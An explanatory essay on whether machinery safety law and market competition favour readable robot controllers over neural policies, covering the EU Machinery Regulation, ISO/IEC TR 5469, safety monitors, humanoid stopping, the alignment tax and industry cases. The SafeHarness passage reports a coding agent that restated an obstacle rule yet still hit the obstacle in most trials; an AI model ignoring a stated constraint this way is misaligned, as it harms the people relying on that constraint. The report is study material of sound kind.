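Developers can also use a hybrid's successes to train its network. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent decide when to hand control to a VLA, then trained the VLA on the recorded episodes. On RoboCasa365, the retrained VLA succeeded 62.2% of the time without the agent or code, compared with 57.4% for the original. When the agent again decided when to hand over control, the success rate rose to 71.2%.

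## Do machinery safety rules favour structured controllers?

European machinery law favours structured controllers for the functions that protect people, but it mostly leaves manufacturers free to use a neural policy for the task itself. A structured controller is one whose behaviour follows from code or equations that engineers can inspect, such as a state machine or model predictive control. A factory arm can run a learned policy behind a conventional monitor that stops the arm when somebody comes too close. This is much harder with a humanoid, because it can fall on somebody when it stops.

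### Safety functions and task controllers

Engineers first list the ways a machine could hurt someone and estimate each risk from how likely the injury is and how bad it would be. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires the manufacturer first to remove the hazard through design if possible, then to add protective measures, and finally to warn users about any remaining risk.

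A safety function carries out one of these protective measures, and its failure could increase the risk. Stopping an arm when a person enters its cell is a safety function, but packing boxes is not, even though the packing program drives the same motors. The machine can be safe even if the packing program is full of mistakes, as long as the stop function is reliable and covers every hazard those mistakes could cause.

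Each safety function must be reliable enough for the risk it controls. ISO 13849 grades reliability in performance levels from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 3. The required level depends on factors such as how severe the injury would be, how often people are near the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. Performance level d and integrity level 2 both cover failure rates between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

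Those rates describe hardware that fails at random, such as a relay that sticks. A software mistake is there from the start, so the standards regulate how developers specify, write, review and test the code. Testing alone is rarely enough. If a machine runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, its failure rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one per million hours would therefore take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years with one machine. Code review can provide some of the missing evidence for a program, but not for a trained network.

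### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It exempts machines built specially for research and temporary laboratory use, probably including some experimental robots.

Its rules for control systems require that faults and errors in the control logic never lead to hazardous situations. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the machine's settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while it learns. These requirements don't ban neural networks or call for a readable policy.

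The rules are stricter for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with some autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If its safety functions rely on software, it must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also give operators a clear explanation of what it is going to do and why. A program with named stages can provide this easily. A VLA that outputs only motion would need something else to produce the explanation, which might then be wrong.

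The form of the software also affects who assesses the machine:

| Part of the machine | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that ensures a safety function | Always involves an outside assessor |
| Conventional person detector or safety logic unit | Manufacturer can assess it alone if it fully follows the relevant harmonised standards |
| Learned policy with no safety function, in a machine outside the listed categories | Manufacturer assesses the machine alone |

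European Union rules require an outside assessment of a learned safety system built into a machine, and that assessment covers only the safety system. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep learning out of their safety functions, but much less reason to keep it out of the task policy.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. Cristal Standards (2025) argues in a blog post that it does, because training has already shaped the network's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, but this interpretation has no legal force. The Regulation's rules on risk assessment suggest that the term does not cover such a network, since they describe hazards that arise as the machine's behaviour evolves during its life. Even this narrower reading might cover an online coding agent, which writes new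 control logic while the robot works. Neither reading would cover a frozen program unless the program used a trained network for a safety function.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

A robot with an AI safety component used to face overlapping requirements in the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. In July 2026 an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, so only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to machinery directly.

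The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are moving to the Machinery Regulation, probably in a similar form. The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

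EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer in principle no longer needs one assessment of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the whole machine. It adds that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

A controller without neural networks may still fall under AI rules. Assessment bodies describe their expertise using a list of AI technologies in the Omnibus. The list includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation, so some rule-based controllers and planners may count as AI.

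### How the standards treat code and networks

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it without changes. According to this text, mature functional safety standards didn't cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. TR 5469 proposes a classification based on how a system uses AI and how well engineers can verify it:

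| Use of AI | Existing standards are sufficient (Class I) | Extra methods can fill the gaps (Class II) | No adequate methods known in 2024 (Class III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a safety function, in developing one, or able to affect one (levels A to C) | Apply existing standards | Add suitable requirements | No accepted route |
| Kept apart from all safety functions (level D) | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

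Simple models whose parameters an engineer sets by hand can belong to Class I, and so can learned models that people can analyse and verify after training. Deep networks usually belong to Class II or III. TR 5469 also mentions extracting knowledge from a trained model and rewriting it as ordinary software, which resembles distillation. But it warns that even decision trees quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. Distilling a network into a tree with 1,024 leaves might therefore do little to help with certification.

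An annex reviews the software methods in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. Most of them, including fault detection, stress testing and black-box testing, also work for AI. Coding rules and static analysis, which checks code without running it, are harder to apply to the trained model than to the software libraries it runs on. Formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

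Test coverage is less informative for a network too. Safety standards can require tests that run every line and branch of the code. For the cucumber-peeling program, engineers would have to test what happens when the blade loses contact. A simple network runs nearly all its code on the first input, so full coverage is almost no evidence of how it will behave on other inputs.

A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Part 1 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions around AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a draft in spring 2026. Its committee-stage voting and comment period closed on 11 April, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS.

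### Is a certified monitor enough?

One can read these rules as favouring structured policies. A manufacturer that already uses code can check the whole robot with familiar methods, and may need fewer protective devices if the program can't command a dangerous motion.

The other interpretation is that only the safety layer needs structure. If a certified monitor prevents every hazardous action, the manufacturer can use any policy to control the machine. The classification in TR 5469 supports this view, because existing standards are sufficient for AI of any class once engineers have separated it from the safety functions. The machine may keep learning while in use. Under the Machinery Regulation, too, learning makes outside assessment compulsory only when it ensures a safety function.

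I find the monitor interpretation more convincing for most arms and vehicles, but it depends on the monitor covering the hazards. TR 5469 describes two common designs. In one, the monitor switches to a simpler back-up controller when it detects a problem. In the other, often called a safety cage, the monitor limits the commands the learned policy can send. If the limits are too tight, the cage mostly determines what the robot does, and the learned policy adds little.

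A program also needs such checks. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) told a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to complete 32 simulated tasks without touching an obstacle. The agent could call a VLA as well as ordinary motion functions. It recognised the obstacle and restated the rule, but still hit the obstacle in most attempts. The researchers added a method for choosing safer grasps and a route check, outside the language model, that rejected any path crossing a box around the obstacle.

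| System | Task completed | Obstacle not moved |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent without the checks | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| π0.5 with an earlier safety filter | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| Coding agent with the checks | 81.2% | 91.9% |

The checks improved both safety and task success, so a safety layer doesn't always reduce performance. But the robot still moved the obstacle in about one attempt in 12, far too often for a certified safety function. The check also relied on a segmentation network to find the obstacle, and that network would be part of the safety function if the obstacle were a person.

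### An arm in a shared cell

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots in its first part and complete robot cells in its second. One method it includes for shared spaces is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches. A simplified version of the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + m$$

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, t_r the monitor's reaction time and t_s the arm's stopping time. The distance b is how far the arm travels while braking, and m is a margin for sensor errors and for an outstretched hand that the sensor misses.

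Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1.5 m/s. The monitor reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.3 seconds, and the margin is 30 cm. The arm travels 22.5 cm while braking steadily, so S is about 1.3 metres. If the monitor slows the arm to 0.25 m/s and it can then stop in 0.1 seconds, S falls to about 0.66 metres. The arm can therefore keep working slowly when someone is a metre away.

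The calculation doesn't depend on the policy, so a manufacturer could replace a Python program with a VLA and keep the same monitor, as long as the monitor enforced the speed limit and the arm's longest stopping distance stayed the same. The extra stops would slow the program and the VLA about equally. The VLA might need training on interrupted motions, though, because its original training data may not include an arm halting in the middle of a grasp.

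The choice of person detector matters more than the choice of controller. A laser scanner with conventional logic can qualify for self-assessment under harmonised standards, but a self-evolving machine-learning system that detects people in camera images requires an outside assessor.

Keeping a safe distance between the arm and people doesn't remove every hazard. The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider held objects that could fall or fly out, and the arm might be holding a knife. Simple rules in the safety layer can address some of these risks, for example by blocking any command to open the gripper outside the bin area. But the safety layer can't easily detect whether a VLA is gripping a bottle too weakly. If a dropped object could injure someone, the manufacturer might have to check the weight and grip by other means, or fence off the cell.

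### A humanoid that can't just switch off

Cutting the power makes most fixed arms safe, because brakes hold the joints, but a standing humanoid may collapse. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. A limp robot would crumple instead, but it could still injure anyone beside it.

Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements. A humanoid could therefore crouch or sit under power and then switch off its motors. A sudden power failure is harder to handle, because the Regulation also requires that a power interruption not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer might need a back-up battery, or a design that lets the robot fold up without hitting anyone.

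A crouch also takes time. If it lasts two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres before it is complete. Adding the robot's height, in case it falls anyway, brings the separation it needs to nearly five metres before allowing for reaction time and sensor errors, so a humanoid in a busy warehouse would be stopping constantly.

The robot also has to balance while it crouches, so the controller that keeps it upright helps carry out the protective measure, and a failure of that controller would increase the risk. The controller therefore probably performs a safety function under the Regulation's definition. If it is learned and counts as self-evolving, the Regulation requires an outside assessor.

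A manufacturer could try to avoid this by using a network for walking and an engineered controller for the crouch. The monitor would then have to switch controllers while the engineered one could still save the robot. In the simplest model of balance, a robot with its centre of mass at height h and moving at speed v can come to rest by placing its foot a distance

$$d = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of its centre of mass. With h at 0.9 metres, d is 30 cm at 1 m/s and 76 cm at 2.5 m/s. If the robot can step only 60 cm ahead, the monitor has to intervene before it reaches about 2 m/s. A real step takes time, so the true limit would be lower.

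According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a monitor for a moving system has to ensure that a safe state remains reachable, and calculated safe regions are typically conservative. The monitor might therefore forbid fast walking that a neural policy could manage, so the robot would lose performance even when it uses such a policy. The calculation also relies on an accurate estimate of the robot's speed, which is hard to get when a foot slips.

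Safety rules could favour structured policies for balance control, where the case for networks is also strong. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, stayed upright with a learned controller on ground where it fell with an engineered one, although those outdoor tests don't show which would be safer for a humanoid in a factory. If an engineered balance controller is easier to certify but lets the robot fall more often, choosing it to simplify certification could make the robot more dangerous.

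ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels, is still in preparation. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. According to the original proposal, hosted by the UK trade association MTA, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. The new standard applies only in workplaces where public access is barred or restricted. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

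*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which implies publication around mid-2028. DIN lists a European version, on which work began in January 2026. Until these humanoid standards are finished, a manufacturer that wants a network to keep a humanoid upright near people may have to convince an outside assessor that the robot is safe without them.

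## Will competition push readable controllers out?

Competition has already pushed a lot of hand-written code out of self-driving cars and humanoid robots, and it will probably push out more wherever networks perform clearly better. Programs are harder to displace in factories, because most industrial robots do repetitive jobs that programs handle well, and a slightly slower controller can still be cheaper overall.

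### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers have long worried that companies won't accept worse performance in exchange for safety. They call this sacrifice an alignment tax, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making an AI aligned (roughly, making it try to do what people want), relative to unaligned AI. The earliest use that Wiktionary's *alignment tax* records is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The interpretability tax on a robot is the same idea applied to readability.

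LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance. For anything in between, Christiano distinguishes getting developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements, from finding methods that lower it.

Sometimes the performance loss is small. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) found that simple alignment measures, such as a carefully written prompt, did not reduce the performance of large language models.

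Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the tax into three parts. The examples in the second column concern InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions:

| Tax | Language models | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation tests | A program completes fewer cycles an hour |
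| Development | InstructGPT cost perhaps 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 | Engineers or coding agents have to write and test the program |
| Time to deployment | Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months | The robot starts work later |

Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance. If a safer model has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

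Aligning a model can also improve its performance. OpenAI's customers mostly preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. In one comparison, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Why rivals might not pay

Leike argues that if two companies sell similar models and one gives up some performance for safety, customers who care about that performance will move to the other. Without a standard that binds every company, even a 10% loss in performance might be prohibitive, especially for models that customers rent over the internet and can quickly replace. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. More people adopted the rivals, although they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

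*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. If the AI is unsafe, a disaster follows and every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

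Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With n teams, the safety level at which no team gains by changing its choice is

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\mu}{n\,e}\right)$$

With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when two teams compete and 0.2 when five do. If two teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), both choose full safety.

Competition is less safe when teams know more about each other. If every team's capability is public, the leader can keep its safety level no higher than Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team, because more caution would tempt the second team to reduce its own safety and overtake. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the average safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

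The model assumes that there is one winner, a disaster ruins everyone equally, caution only slows a team down, and the teams can't make binding agreements. Few of these assumptions hold for factory robots. Dozens of suppliers can coexist, a supplier can sell safety as a feature, and a crushed pallet in one factory doesn't harm every other robot company.

The model fits better if one company could dominate general-purpose humanoids, because each developer would then have a reason to launch early. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* adds that, before release, the danger of a rival launching first is psychologically more salient than a harm that may never happen.

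### A firm's choice

A buyer of factory robots faces a less dramatic decision. Suppose a robot arm earns $0.50 per cycle and runs for 4,000 hours a year. A neural policy completes 60 cycles an hour and a readable program 54. The buyer should choose the program if

$$S > 0.50 \times 4{,}000 \times (60 - 54) = \$12{,}000$$

where S is how much the program saves each year on everything else. A 10% gap is realistic. In November 2026 the frozen programs of Ruan and colleagues scored 12% lower on efficiency than the best trained policy on their dexterous-hand benchmark, though no factory would buy either at a success rate near 60%.

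The main savings are likely to be in certification, downtime, training data and liability. Here are two cases with invented amounts, in which each hour of downtime costs the neural policy's $30 of output:

| Yearly saving from choosing the program | Network stops for 50 extra hours | Network stops for 200 extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Downtime | $1,500 | $6,000 |
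| Training data | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Liability and insurance | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $9,500 | $14,000 |
| Better choice | Network, by $2,500 | Program, by $2,000 |

The program is the better choice in the second case because the network is unreliable, but only on a small scale. If the buyer pays for certification and data once, however many robots use them, a buyer with two robots saves $21,000 by choosing the program but loses $24,000 of output, so the network is better even with 200 hours of extra downtime. Networks therefore suit large fleets doing the same task, while small factories with unusual jobs have more reason to keep programs.

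The $12,000 loss can also shrink or disappear. If the next machine on the line accepts only 50 parts an hour, both controllers earn the same.

A factory with room for more robots can also make up for the lost speed by adding them, much as Leike's safer model makes up for lost performance with extra computing. Ten robots at 54 cycles an hour do the work of nine at 60, so the tax is 11% more robots. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) gives the market value of industrial robot installations as $16.7 billion, which works out at roughly $30,000 a robot. Even if installation and tooling triple that price, a tenth robot costs less than the $108,000 of output that nine slower robots would lose in a year.

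A delay in deployment can matter more than a difference in speed. A robot that starts work six months late loses 2,000 hours, or $60,000 of output at the faster rate, which is as much as the program's lower speed costs in five years. Either kind of controller could be delayed, because engineers have to write a program and an outside assessor might have to review a network that performs a safety function.

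### Companies that replaced code

Tesla gave up readable code on a large scale. In January 2024 Elon Musk told investors that version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software was "a complete architectural rewrite" (transcript in Rev, 2024). According to the release notes, copied in Tessie's *Version 2023.44.30.20* (2024), a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ for driving on city streets. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla made the same change for highways at the end of September 2024.

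Tesla once built its driving software from separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug", its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla moved away from modules despite this advantage because, Elluswamy said, human values are difficult to codify.

One example is a large puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. Doing so is usually dangerous, but here the driver can see that nobody is coming. Elluswamy argues that programmers can't easily write down such trade-offs, while a network can learn them from human drivers. A program could represent this particular rule, so the loss looks mostly like a search gap. The engineers probably failed because there were so many such rules and finding them all took too much work.

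There is some evidence that the network also drove better. In crowdsourced data, the distance cars drove between interventions had appeared to increase hugely after version 12.5. According to Fortune, the highway improvement looked much more gradual once observers left out the 12.5 builds from before the September switch. Part of the increase therefore seems to have come from dropping the old highway code, although volunteers' records are a rough measure and Tesla may have changed other things at the same time.

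Tesla has since brought its approach to paying customers. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in some US cities, and Tesla had begun selling it to selected buyers.

The humanoid robot company Figure made a similar change in January 2026. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that replaces 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++ for balance and coordination. The network has 10 million weights and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and in over 200,000 parallel simulations. Two larger networks above it interpret the scene and choose the motions.

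Figure objects mainly to how conventional robots switch between controllers. A robot with separate programs for walking and grasping has to walk, stop, steady itself, reach, grasp and walk again. In a four-minute demonstration of the new system, a robot emptied and loaded a dishwasher, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. But The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure published no error rates and did not say how many attempts the video took. The demonstration shows that the network can do the task, but it doesn't provide the data a buyer would need to fill in the table above.

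Boston Dynamics announced in 2024 that it had added a policy trained by reinforcement learning to the walking software of its four-legged robot Spot, while keeping model predictive control.

The code that Tesla and Figure discarded was readable only in a limited sense. At 50 lines a page, Tesla's would fill 6,000 pages and Figure's about 2,200. Engineers could test the parts and trace a fault to one of them, but no single person could have predicted the car's behaviour from the code. These are therefore examples of competition removing debuggable code, but not of it removing controllers short enough to understand as a whole.

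### Waymo's partial structure

Waymo, which Axios describes as having a commanding lead in robotaxis, has moved in the same direction, but not as far. It once used many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. The cars now run a few large networks instead.

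Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that keeps some structure. Training adjusts the whole system together, as at Tesla, but the networks also output a list of objects, their properties and the layout of the road, which engineers can compare with what was really there. A separate layer on the car checks every planned path against limits from physics and traffic law, and can block any that violate them.

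These features help people check the system, but they don't make its driving decisions readable. Waymo describes the validation layer as AI-based and partly built with reinforcement learning, so it isn't a short list of rules either.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said the company had tried pure end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, and found that they could not meet its safety standards at the scale where it operates. If this is right, extra structure improves the product rather than reducing its performance. Waymo has not published a comparison that would let outsiders check this, and Axios notes that a high bar for safety also protects Waymo's head start of more than 15 years.

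The difference between the companies may be smaller than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI points out that Wayve, a British company that promotes end-to-end driving, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram. It also suggests that Tesla and Wayve, which raised $1 billion in 2024, play down such modules because investors like the simpler story.

That suspicion raises a problem for the argument about competition. Young robotics companies compete for investors as well as customers, and investors see demonstrations and designs long before anyone has counted cycles or breakdowns. A company might drop readable code because networks attract money, even if a program would have served its eventual customers better.

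Some companies are trying to make their networks easier to inspect instead of returning to code. Tesla has built tools for interpreting and testing its network, according to Teslarati. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network, which is meant to explain a driving network's decisions in terms people understand. If such tools work well, buyers will have less reason to pay extra for a program.

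### Five million industrial robots

Industrial arms far outnumber humanoids, though cars and humanoids get most of the attention. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts five million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

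It doesn't count how many of these robots run learned policies. Few probably do, because about 4.4 million of them were installed before 2025, and the VLAs that now compete with programs had barely appeared by then. Some do use neural networks for perception, such as finding parts in a bin.

Conventional programs will also remain common for years, whatever buyers choose next. If installations rise steadily between the forecasts, factories will add about 2.9 million robots from 2026 to 2029. Even if all of them ran neural policies, the older robots would outnumber them at the end of 2029, unless factories had scrapped or installed new software on more than two million of the older ones.

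The robots already installed are weaker evidence of whether programs or neural networks are winning, because a robot bought in 2018 reflects the technology of 2018. Factories also choose jobs that suit programs and make those jobs easier by adding fixtures that hold each part in the same place. If a welding arm repeats one path all day, a neural policy can improve little on its program. Most jobs that programs can't do have no robot yet, so networks could take nearly all of the new work without replacing any existing programs.

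Switching robot controllers is also harder than switching language models, the market Leike discusses. A factory that replaces a robot's controller may have to repeat its risk assessment, stop the line for tests and retrain its technicians. It might therefore choose a network that is 10% faster for a new installation but not replace an existing controller for the same gain.

Change may be easier to find among robots outside factory cells, because fixtures can't keep their surroundings constant. Shipments of professional service robots rose 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and 117,000 of them were transport and logistics robots. The federation doesn't report how these robots are controlled either. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between humanoids and practical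 machines, which suggests that humanoids get more headlines than their sales justify.

Rules can change the outcome by making every supplier accept the same performance loss. European machinery law does this for some safety functions, but it leaves the task policy mostly unrestricted. It also covers a small market. Germany installed fewer than 25,000 robots in 2025, or 41% of the European Union's total, so the EU accounts for only about a tenth of new robots worldwide, while China accounts for 59%.

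### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

Robotics is a good field for testing claims about the alignment tax because people can measure the performance they give up. Factory managers know how many cycles a robot completes, how often it stops and what each failure costs. Buyers spend their own money, and engineers can compare a program and a network on the same arm. It is much harder to measure how much a safeguard reduces a chatbot's usefulness, because users want many different things from it.

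Arguments that competition pushes out safety assume that safer systems perform worse, but programs perform worse on some tasks and better on others. In drone racing, a model predictive controller came within 0.6% of a neural policy's lap time. Distilled trees lost 44% of the return on HalfCheetah, while frozen programs beat every published policy on most DexJoCo tasks. Where programs perform better, competition favours them even if nobody values readability.

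Buyers also suffer many of the harms themselves. Suppose the program in the factory example prevents $20,000 of expected damage and injury a year but loses $12,000 of output. A factory that would pay for 90% of that harm avoids $18,000 in expected losses, so it chooses the program. If 90% of the harm falls on other people instead, the factory avoids only $2,000 and chooses the network. A fenced robot arm is close to the first case, while a robotaxi that might hit a pedestrian is closer to the second unless courts and insurers make its owner pay. In the racing model, most of the harm falls on people who never chose the system.

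Finally, a readable robot program isn't necessarily aligned with human values. If the code keeps an arm moving while a guard is open, the arm will hit whoever reaches in, however easy the code is to read. Elluswamy argues that a network trained on human driving comes closer to human values than code does. The essay *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* objects that a network may learn the wrong lesson from the same data. It might learn to brake whenever the car in front shows its brake lights, when the human drivers were really braking for a red light further ahead. An engineer could find and correct that rule in a program, but might discover it in a network only when the car brakes for no good reason.
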